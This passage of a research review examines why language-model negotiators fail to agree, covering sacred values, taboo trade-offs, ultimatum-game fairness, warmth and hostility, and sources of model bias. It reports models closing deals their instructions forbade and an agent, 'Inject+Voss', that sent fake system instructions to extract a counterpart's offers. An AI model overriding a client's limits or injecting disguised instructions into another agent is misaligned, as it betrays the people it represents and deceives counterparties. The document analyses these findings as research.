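People thought better of the director if he deliberated for a long time when choosing between two children, but worse of him if he did so in a taboo trade-off between a child and money. Even when he chose to save the boy over the money, average outrage was 3.43 if he had hesitated and 1.51 if he had not. This is awkward for negotiators, who spend most of their time making and weighing offers.

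People also disagree about what is sacred. In another experiment by the same researchers, the sale of things such as votes, organs and adoption rights outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. Declared sacred values are not always firm, either. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade once someone describes it as routine or tragic.

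### When a better offer meets more resistance

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested sacred values in a real dispute by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All participants opposed the compromises, but some said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the compromises. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists, and they made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

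Each participant read one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and admit no Palestinian refugees. The second added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so this concession gave the settlers no practical benefit.

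The money reduced opposition among settlers who were not absolutists, but it made the absolutists angrier and more willing to support violent resistance. The Palestinian students split the same way. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among absolutist students, for example, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust.

This increase in opposition when someone adds money is called the backfire effect. A test of whether a model treats something as sacred should look for this effect and not just for refusal, because a stubborn bargainer also turns down money.

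Reasonable suspicion about what the extra money was meant to hide is an unlikely explanation for the absolutists' reaction, because participants who were not absolutists read the same offers and became less opposed. The symbolic concessions did not seem to work through trust either, since they did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully. The main weakness of the evidence is that nobody negotiated, so the participants' answers show what angered them but not what they would have refused in a real deal.

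A dispute over sacred issues can still have a bargaining zone. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to value 256 possible deals, and both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular included freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. These valuations are for whole groups, so the absolutists in each group may still have rejected all 55.

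### Refusals that look alike in a model

Suppose a model represents the seller of the dead brother's bicycle and rejects every price. The simplest explanation is an instruction in the role prompt never to sell. Another is that the model learned to refuse in post-training. An assistant trained to decline harmful requests might refuse to bargain over a kidney or a vote, and might extend the habit to a family keepsake. Or the model may have a fixed ranking in which even a tiny amount of one good outweighs any amount of another. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

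A fixed ranking is a pattern of choices, so it could itself come from the prompt or from any stage of training. The stage may be hard to guess, since Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found that the choice of pretrained model affected such trade-offs more persistently than the feedback data did. An experimenter can still tell the three cases apart by changing the model's instructions:

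| Why the seller's model refuses | After deleting "never sell" from the prompt | When it represents the buyer instead |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt sets a limit | It sells | It buys at an ordinary price |
| Post-training taught it to avoid such deals | It still refuses | It refuses to buy |
| It ranks owning the bicycle above any sum | It still refuses | It pays as much as it can |

None of these explanations predicts that a model will refuse more firmly as the price rises. A model that showed this backfire effect would therefore be doing something else, probably imitating people who hold sacred values.

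### A limit written into the role

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a sacred value in a negotiation between models. It used a case called Site Purchase to screen models for further study. The seller refused to sell a site at any price unless its current use continued, while the buyer insisted on being free to change that use. Their price limits overlapped, but no deal could satisfy both, so the right response was to walk away.

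Each of 232 models played both sides six times. Of these, 149 walked away every time. The other 83, more than a third, closed at least one deal that their instructions explicitly ruled out.

The 149 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhu and colleagues next gave those models a job negotiation in which good deals were available, and only 20 reached a valid agreement in all six attempts. Some of the others may have "walked away" from the site because they often failed to complete any deal. The researchers later dropped some models for problems that included refusing to negotiate. The models could have learned to refuse in post-training, but Zhu and colleagues do not say how many refusals there were or what the models objected to.

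### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, all since superseded, a series of decisions that earlier researchers had put to people. In each decision, two patients needed the only available kidney. They found choices that seem to follow a fixed ranking.

In the first set of 14 pairs, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model answered the whole set 60 times. When only age or only drinking differed, the models usually agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's, with minority answers making up 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's choices, compared with 17% of people's.

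A second set tested how the attributes trade off. Dickerson and colleagues combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no major problems or skin cancer in remission). This gave eight patients and 28 pairs, which 289 people had judged. People generally put age first, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 always chose the younger patient, so drinking and health made no difference in the 16 pairs with one young and one old patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

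These choices don't prove that the models had a fixed ranking. A model could give a patient 10 points for being 30 rather than 70, 4 points for drinking little and 3 for good health. A young heavy drinker with a history of cancer would get 10 points and an old, healthy, light drinker 7, so the model would always choose the younger patient at these ages. But it would still be making trade-offs, because it would choose the older patient if the age gap were only 10 years and worth 2.5 points. With only two ages in the set, its choices look the same as those of a model that would favour a patient of 49 over one of 50 regardless of drinking or health.

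The last set used cases that had divided people in an earlier experiment. The models often would not let a patient's dependants or drinking habits outweigh the number of serious crimes the patient had committed, although people would. This is the nearest the models came to treating something as beyond trade. But the choice was between two patients and nobody offered money, so it resembles Tetlock's tragic trade-off more than his taboo one. The models also gave someone the kidney every time, whereas a negotiator who will not trade leaves without a deal.

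Dickerson and colleagues measured indecision by repeating the first set with the option of flipping a coin. People took this option fairly evenly across the cases, but the models rarely took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it most often of the models, though still much less often than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". The wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

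Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a decision easier, though still upsetting, because they rule out weighing the options. A lack of hesitation could therefore be a sign of a sacred value, but a model that applies a simple rule, or that nearly always gives its most probable answer, would not hesitate either.

Further training changed the models' priorities quite easily. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on 10 more from each person. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, and the trained models came closer to people in how they treated drinking. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice.

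### Negotiating between opposed values

In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) had models with opposed values negotiate. Two copies of Qwen3-14B, each given a persona such as "cut costs" or "maximize quality", discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed on a plan. The copies were then trained with reinforcement learning, with a score of zero for any negotiation that ended without agreement.

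About 91% of negotiations ended in agreement at the start of training and about 97% at the end, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. So opposed values alone rarely prevented agreement, but these values were far from sacred. The prompts told each copy to take the other's aims into account, and the judge could declare an agreement while minor details were still open. The scoring also penalized any copy that held to its principles until time ran out, much as the scores in the Bergemann experiments trained models to close deals.

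In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One copy had to protect confidentiality and the other had to pursue justice. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which satisfies both values as long as the client agrees. Both sides could accept this without settling what to do if the client refused. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. The dilemmas also had no payoffs, so nobody can tell whether the failed negotiations missed a deal that both personas should have preferred.

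### Whether a firm limit ends the talks

A firm limit narrows the range of possible deals but may not eliminate it. Suppose the brother painted his name on the bicycle, and his sister will sell only to someone who promises not to paint over it. The buyer would pay up to $60 without this condition and $52 with it, so the bargaining zone shrinks from $40–$60 to $40–$52. If she states the condition at the start, she and the buyer only have to agree on a price. If she keeps it to herself, the buyer may mention that he plans to repaint the frame, and she may leave without explaining why. That would be an impasse, because a sale with the promise would have left both better off. If the promise lowered the most he would pay by more than $20, there would be no bargaining zone, and she would be right to leave.

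A limit that the other side believes can also help its holder. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating models, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's view that sticking to a constraint is a strategic move. A buyer who is sure that the seller can't go below $50 has to offer at least $50 or lose the bicycle. But if he is equally committed to paying at most $45, they lose a sale that would have suited both. The benchmark also penalizes models that agree when no deal should happen, since a limit protects a client from a losing trade only if the model keeps to it.

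A sincere limit can sound like a bluff, because any seller gains if the buyer believes she can hardly bear to part with the bicycle. A buyer who suspects a bluff will probably raise his bid, which is the response most likely to offend someone who means it. A model following a limit in its prompt might not resist more strongly after the higher bid, but the talks could run out of rounds while the buyer kept adding money. Stating the condition early would avoid this, but a buyer who knows how much the name matters to her can pretend that the promise costs him $15 and ask for a discount.

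### A test for the backfire effect

Several searches of the literature found no test of taboo trade-offs or of the backfire effect in language models. The experiments by Ginges and colleagues are a good template, but as with the injury case, a test for models should use an invented dispute, such as one village wanting to quarry a hill where another buries its dead.

Each copy of the model would represent the second village and receive one of several offers for the hill. The basic offer would include only a peace agreement. Others would add $10,000, $1 million or $100 million from a neutral fund, so that the copies could not infer the stone's value from the sum. A final version would replace the money with a formal apology for earlier damage to the graves. Some copies would rate how strongly they opposed the offer, and others would accept or refuse it.

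If the model merely had a strong preference for keeping the hill, its opposition should fall as the money increased. If it was following a limit in the prompt, a refusal learned in post-training or a fixed ranking, its opposition should stay about the same. Only a backfire effect would make it rise. The experimenter should run the test with three prompts: one that forbids the sale, one that describes the village's beliefs without forbidding anything, and one that mentions only the hill. If opposition rose with the money only under the second prompt, the model would be imitating the villagers it had read about, which might not suit a village that wanted to hear every offer.

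To test whether such refusals cause impasse, the two villages' models would then need to negotiate freely. The instructions should rank the possible outcomes instead of pricing them, because a dollar value for an apology would imply that the matter is for sale. A ranking is enough to identify an impasse. If both villages ranked an apology combined with quarrying on another hill above no deal, any talks that failed would have missed an outcome both preferred. In half of the negotiations, the second village would announce at the start that the burial ground was not for sale. If the talks failed mostly when it had not announced this, the cause would be the hidden limit rather than the sacred value itself.

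## Walking away from unfair or hostile partners

People also turn down money to punish a partner who has been unfair or insulting. Suppose the bicycle buyer is about to agree to a price of $50 when the seller calls him a cheat. If the buyer leaves, they each lose $10, but he may think the satisfaction of punishing the seller is worth it.

Economists study this behaviour with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10 with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares, and if she rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but people routinely reject low offers. As Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparks of Rationality*, this makes sense if people also value fairness or self-respect. The rejection is still an impasse, because an even split would have left both players better off. But rejecting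 $1 doesn't require a biased, self-serving judgment of fairness, since anyone can see that $1 out of $10 is a small share.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a responder's dislike of unequal splits with a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999. If she gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the outcome is worth x − α(y − x) to her, where α is how strongly she dislikes getting less. Rejecting is worth 0, so she accepts an offer of s dollars out of $10 if s − α(10 − 2s) is at least 0, which means s is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). She accepts $2.50 or more if α is 0.5, and $3.33 or more if α is 1. The threshold stays below $5 however large α is, so disliking getting less never leads her to reject an even split.

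To estimate α for a model, the researchers make each offer 100 times and find the lowest one that the model accepts more than half the time. Because offers are in whole dollars, this gives only a range for α. A model that usually rejects $2 and usually accepts $3 has an α between 0.33 and 0.75.

### Models as responders

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether a proposer's manner matters as well as the split. One copy of GPT-4 proposed how to divide ten tokens, and another accepted or rejected the proposal. Binkyte told the proposer to be respectful or dismissive, to give a clear reason or a vague one, and to offer five, four or three tokens. Half of the 120 runs presented the task as a collaboration and half as a competition.

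The responder almost always rejected 7:3 splits. It accepted 6:4 splits mainly when the proposer was both respectful and clear. In the collaborative version it accepted most even splits but rejected some because of how the proposer spoke. In one case, the proposer announced an even split and put itself in charge of the most important work, and the responder rejected the offer, complaining of its "demeaning tone". No value of α explains that rejection, because the split was even.

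However, the responder's instructions explain much of this behaviour, since they were to assess the tone and justification and decide based on perceived fairness. The example Binkyte prints also doesn't mention what happens after a rejection, so the responder may not have known it would lose anything by refusing, whereas a person who rejects $2 knows she is giving up $2. Binkyte reports that tone mattered more when the agents were collaborating and explanation mattered more when they were competing, but each half of that comparison rests on only 60 runs.

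Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran a $10 game in which the proposer could make up to five offers, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected them all. Six models played 2,700 games, with prompts that made each agent greedy, fair or selfless. Two fair agents always reached a deal. Two greedy agents reached one in 93.7% of games, failing in about 19 of 300.

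As proposers, the greedy agents kept 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected. The researchers suggest that post-training made the models too cooperative to play the greedy role fully, but they did not test any model without post-training.

The rules also made agreement easy. The $10 did not shrink between rounds, so only the fifth rejection cost any money. A responder who wants more money has good reason to reject a low first offer and see whether the next one is better, although Yadav and colleagues treat accepting the first offer as the rational response. Most rejections may therefore have been haggling rather than punishment.

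Yadav and colleagues count a selfless responder as consistent with its role if it rejects an offer that favours it. Two selfless agents could therefore reach an impasse and end up with nothing because each insists that the other take more.

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, and then had it play the responder. They either described the emotion in the prompt or added a numerical pattern associated with that emotion to the model's internal activity. Sadness and disgust made the model reject more unfair offers, as they do in people.

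This does not show that the model rejects offers for the same reason a sad person does. In a gambling test, a prompt describing fear made the model refuse every gamble, while changing its internal activity produced a milder, more human-like shift. Tak and colleagues suggest that prompts lead the model to reason about how an emotion should affect a choice. A model told that it is sad may reject a low offer because its training text describes sad people doing so. The experiment did not include an insult from the other side, which would be the nearest equivalent to these prompts in a real negotiation.

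### Concern for fairness or a familiar game

The ultimatum game is one of the best-known experiments in economics, so it probably appears many times in models' training text. A model that recognises the game could reject $2 because it has learned from that text that people do, or accept $2 because it has learned that a purely self-interested player would. Neither answer would show how the model treats an unfair offer in an ordinary negotiation.

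Changing one rule would help separate recognition from a concern for fairness. Suppose the proposer keeps $8 whether or not the responder takes her $2. Rejecting would no longer punish him and would make the outcome even less equal. If α is 1, accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to her and rejecting is worth 0 − 8 = −8, so she should accept. In the ordinary game, where rejecting is worth 0, she should reject the same $2. A model that had only learned that responders reject low offers might reject the $2 under both rules.

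A second change would separate punishment from a dislike of inequality. If a random draw sets the split instead of the proposer, there is nobody to punish, but the shares are just as unequal. A model that rejected $2 only when the proposer had chosen the split would be punishing the proposer. An experimenter should also disguise the game, for example as a negotiation between two plumbers who must agree how to divide a $10,000 fee before their customer will pay it.

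If a model did give up money to punish unfairness, its client might not mind. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people find it no less appropriate for a model to reject an ultimatum offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. But a client may approve of rejecting unfair offers in principle and still object to losing the money, so a model should find out its client's preference before it rejects any.

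### Warmth and deals in the MIT competition

Unlike the responder in an ultimatum game, who can only accept or reject, agents in a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could haggle in their own words and leave at any time. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people to write prompts for the agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old, and negotiated with every other agent. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a chair. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

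The 2025 preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the journal PNAS in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). One researcher independently rated some of the prompts as a check. The table shows what the preprint's statistical estimates imply for the coldest and warmest possible prompts, with dominance set to zero.

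| Outcome | Warmth 0 | Warmth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal, price only | 55% | 73% |
| Chance of a deal, several issues | 57% | 73% |
| Agent's own points, several issues, all negotiations | 1,199 | 1,458 |
| Agent's own points, several issues, deals only | 1,804 | 1,744 |
| Both sides' total value, several issues, all negotiations | 2,878 | 3,425 |
| Both sides' total value, several issues, deals only | 4,296 | 4,297 |

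Warm agents did better because they closed more deals. When agents reached a deal, the warmest earned slightly less than the coldest, and the total value was the same. Dominance had no measurable effect on the deal rate. Among completed deals on several issues, raising dominance from 0 to 100 added about 41 points to the agent's own score and lowered the total by about 11. In the chair sale, neither warmth nor dominance had a statistically significant effect on the value an agent claimed. The preprint's summary, that warm agents claimed less and dominant agents more once they had a deal, therefore holds only for negotiations over several issues.

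Every agent faced the same three scenarios, so a missing bargaining zone cannot explain why cold agents agreed less often than warm ones. These differences in deal rates are therefore evidence about impasse.

It is less clear that warmth itself caused the extra deals, because the entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and a careful entrant might write a prompt that is both warmer and better in other ways. One of the coldest prompts, which scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. The overall winner, NegoMate, reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. Its prompt told it to prepare by working out its priorities and when to walk away, so its success may owe as much to preparation as to manner.

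A high warmth score doesn't mean generous terms. The prompt called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and told the agent to thank the other side constantly. It also suggested offering $0 for a table in return for help selling ten more.

### Why partners left the ruthless agent

An agent called "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt, modelled on Donald Trump's book, told it to open with extreme demands, lie about deadlines, attack the other side personally and issue ultimatums. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. It lost so many deals that it struggled to claim value, its only aim.

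The prompt combined hostility with bad terms, so these walkouts may not be punishment for insults, though they look like it. The bicycle buyer, whose limit is $60, should leave even a polite seller who insists on $120. The agent's demands and its reluctance to concede could have driven its partners away even if its tone had no effect. Some partners may also have been prompted to leave hostile negotiations.

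The agent "Therapist 2.0" was almost as dominant, scoring 85, but scored 95 for warmth. It was prompted to build rapport above all else, as a therapist would, and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. According to MIT Sloan, it was good at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving its partners satisfied. This fits the finding that dominance alone did not lower the deal rate. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that warmth helped agents keep the other side engaged. Therapist 2.0 also kept asking what its partners wanted and why, which would help it find terms that suited both sides regardless of its tone.

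Partners don't always leave an agent that exploits them. The agent "Inject+Voss" sent messages disguised as system instructions, asking the other agent to list its offers from first to last, then used the answers to press for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on partners' ratings of the experience, yet it claimed more value than any other. If their dissatisfaction made it lose any deals, that loss was smaller than its gain from the trick.

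An experimenter could test whether hostility itself drives agents away by having a program make the same offers in the same order in two sets of negotiations over a bicycle, with insults in one set and courtesies in the other. Each agent would have a stated limit, and the last offer would fall within it. Any extra walkouts in the hostile set would then be impasses caused by the tone. Insults can also give a buyer a practical reason to leave, since an abusive seller may cheat. The experimenter could remove that reason by telling the agent that a mechanic has inspected the bicycle and that payment follows delivery.

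### An angry dispute over a jersey

In a dispute, the two sides may already be angry when talks begin. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared models with people in a role-played dispute from the KODIS collection. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for his terminally ill nephew and says the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the jersey matched the advertisement. Each has posted a hostile review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and an apology from each side.

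The researchers took 248 dialogues between people and had each of four models produce 250 more by talking to a copy of itself. They gave the agents personality traits and priorities in the same proportions as the human participants. A classifier rated the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and GPT-4.1 labelled the strategies in each dialogue, such as making a proposal, citing a rule or threatening the other side. In the table, a strategy gap of 0 would mean a model's dialogues differ from human ones only as much as human dialogues differ from each other.

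| Negotiators | Talks ending in a walkout | Average rounds | Average anger | Strategy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 0.29 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.65 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.47 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.47 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.50 | 0.102 |

All four models, since superseded, expressed more anger than people did, but angry language was a poor guide to whether talks would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the most anger and never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed less and walked away from more than half of its negotiations. A model can also argue much as people do without reproducing their failures to agree. Claude's mix of strategies was by far the closest to people's, but none of its talks ended in a walkout, compared with 13% of human talks.

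In one of Claude's dialogues, a furious exchange still ended in a deal. The buyer and seller accused each other of ruining their reputations, and the seller refused to apologise for sending what he had advertised. The buyer then gave up the refund because clearing his name mattered more to him than the money. In return, the seller apologised for his review, and each side removed what it had posted.

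Some of the walkouts may not have been impasses in the strict sense. Kwon and colleagues do not report what each side would get if it left, so nobody can calculate how many failed talks missed a deal that both sides should have preferred. They also note that the models sometimes bargained in ways that did not match their assigned priorities. A model that bargains hard over a low-priority issue may walk away because it has misapplied its priorities, not because of how the other side behaved.

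### Steady personas and walkouts

Even if agents walk out on hostile partners, the hostility may not affect their later behaviour the way it often affects people's. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) argue that an agent can stay warm towards a hostile partner and begin its next negotiation with exactly the same personality. They want to use agents to test theories of negotiation because human negotiators change their behaviour when they are tired, emotional or provoked. One negotiation can also affect the next for people, and Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which people who were more satisfied with one negotiation got better results in the next.

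The claim about carry-over holds when each negotiation is a fresh conversation, because nothing from the previous one reaches the model. But an agent that keeps notes can carry information from one negotiation to the next. In Chen's experiments with arbitrary groups, a record of how people had behaved strongly affected how agents treated them. An agent that noted a supplier's lie last month may refuse the supplier's offer this month, and the refusal may be justified.

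The claim that agents hold their personality steady within a negotiation is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the Claude dialogue above, the seller's anger fell to 0.15 when he offered to trade one review for the other, rose to 0.96 when the buyer insisted on an apology, and fell to 0.21 when he agreed to give one. The model's tone changed with the course of the argument, though this is not a direct counterexample, because Kwon and colleagues assigned general personality traits, not a fixed level of warmth.

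The walkouts from "The Art of the Deal" do not refute the claim either. An agent can thank the seller warmly and leave, so its manner can stay the same while its decision depends on how the other side behaves. That decision determines whether talks reach an impasse, and an experiment that measures only the agent's warmth would miss a change in it.

Vaccaro and Curhan acknowledge that the same persona may produce different behaviour in different models. The jersey dispute supports this, since agents with similar mixes of personalities walked away from 0% to 53% of their talks, depending on the model.

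A fixed persona can also cause impasse. The prompt for "The Art of the Deal" told the agent to double down whenever the other side cornered it. A person who lost several sales that way might soften, but an agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones will keep losing sales until someone rewrites the prompt.

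## Tracing biases to pretraining or later training

An impasse caused by a persona is easy to trace to the prompt, but a bias that nobody asked for is harder to explain. The model could have learned it from human text in pretraining or from examples and ratings in post-training, and researchers cannot tell which by watching finished models negotiate. The best evidence comes from studies that compared versions of the same model at different stages of training, although they tested simple choices and estimates rather than negotiations.

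### Which biases appear, and how strongly

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. For each bias, they wrote two prompts that differed only in a detail that tends to mislead people, then adapted the pair to 200 management scenarios, for 30,000 tests in all. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One prompt asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

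Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the detail shifted the model's answer in the same direction as it would shift a person's. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger answer, so a shift from 40% to 60% scores 0.33.

The average anchoring score was 0.39 but ranged from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Favouritism towards one's own group averaged 0.41, with GPT-4o scoring 0.00 and Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.85. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, but not always in the human direction. For example, the models on average preferred change, while people tend to prefer the status quo. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size or general ability and how biased it was.

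They also report the average size of each model's scores, ignoring direction, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41. This is a poor measure of bias, because a program that answered at random scored 0.54, higher than every model. Random answers to two prompts often differ, which raises the score. When direction was counted, the random program averaged about zero on each bias, as it should, so scores that include direction are more reliable.

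Newer reasoning models also show biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes another survey, covering eight biases, in which models gave biased answers in 18% to 57% of cases. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were better at resisting the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, but showed no comparable improvement on the other biases.

### Nudges that move models more than people

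Malberg and colleagues tested only models, so their scores cannot show whether models are more biased than people. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares 14 models with people, using a game that people had already played. Each player sees a table of hidden prize values, pays to uncover some, and then picks one of several baskets of prizes. The researchers added nudges, such as a default basket the player could accept at the start.

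People chose the default basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it was not the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini accepted the default every time. In other rounds, the researchers suggested a random basket before the player chose. People took the suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on either nudge.

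This was only partly visible in earnings, because the default was usually a good basket and accepting it blindly earned about as many points as people's more selective choices. The random suggestions didn't help in this way, and most models earned 137 to 166 points with them, compared with 171 to 174 for people.

GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults with minimal reasoning but fewer than people did with medium reasoning, which cost roughly 100 times as much. However, reasoning does not always make models resist nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents that shop by operating a screen chose a preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a lot of it. When the page presented a product as popular with others, reasoning raised the figure from 96% to 98%. Without a nudge, the figure would have been 50%. In more than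 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models, the MIT Media Lab found that agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

A negotiator this easily led might accept a lease's standard terms or a mediator's first suggestion without checking whether they suit its client. But Cherep and colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show which stage of training made the models so compliant.

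### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that had also received instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of instructions and good responses. One GPT-3 version was also trained on human ratings.

They measured three biases. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble worth more on average. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible. For example, someone might accept the argument "all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow. The decoy effect is a shift in choice between two options when someone adds a clearly worse third one. The certainty effect and belief bias usually grew, but the results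 for the decoy effect were mixed. The belief bias scores in the table are for invalid arguments.

| Bias | Model family | Base model | After instruction tuning | After human ratings too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Certainty effect | T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | – |
| Certainty effect | Mistral | 0.03 | 0.29 | – |
| Belief bias | GPT-3 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Belief bias | T5 | 0.03 | 0.39 | – |
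| Belief bias | Mistral | 0.05 | 0.31 | – |

The T5 models' change in the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The GPT-3 figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because OpenAI did not publish exactly how the versions differ.

A base model can have a low bias score without reasoning well. In the decoy test, the GPT-3 base model picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so it had no preference for a decoy to change. The GPT models also became better at logic as their belief bias grew. The base models may have been too poor at the tasks to make human mistakes. One result that supports this is that the Mistral base model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated questions and answers in the prompt to show the format. The tuned version scored about the same without these examples. The other base models stayed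 close to zero.

### Swapping the instruction data

The 2023 comparison could not show whether instruction tuning creates a bias or brings out one that pretraining left in the model. To separate the two, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the instruction data. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists mainly of conversations with an assistant. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The original tuned versions had clearly different biases; for example, T5 showed the certainty effect, while OLMo showed a slight reverse effect.

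To save computing time, the researchers trained a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They scored every model on the 30 biases from Malberg and colleagues, and on the certainty effect and belief bias.

The researchers first measured how much the scores varied by chance. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights, so two runs with identical data can produce different models. They trained each model three times on its own data with different seeds, and the scores sometimes varied a lot. OLMo's three versions scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on preference for the status quo, so two favoured change and one did not. Averaging the three runs helped, but across all the biases the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the original tuned models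 (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A difference between two finished models on a single bias may therefore be due to chance in training.

Each base model was then also fine-tuned on the other's instruction data (cross-tuning), again with three seeds, for a total of twelve models. The models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other across base models if the instruction data determined the biases, while all six OLMo models should resemble each other if pretraining did.

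The researchers treated each model's 32 bias scores as coordinates, just as two scores would place it on a flat chart, and counted models as more similar the closer together they were. They then grouped the models by base model and, separately, by instruction data, and checked which grouping put similar models together.

One of their measures, the silhouette score, takes the difference between a model's average distance from its own group and its average distance from the other group, and divides it by the larger of the two distances. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score of 0 means models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

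| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models' biases depended more on their base model than on their later training. When given the separate scores for each scenario, an algorithm that sorted the models into two groups, without information about their training, also separated them almost perfectly by base model, with two exceptions. Individual biases followed the same pattern. The OLMo models were less likely to accept a valid argument when it concerned real things than when it used invented words, with average scores of −0.20 after Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan. The T5 models were more likely to accept it, with scores of 0.08 and 0.10.

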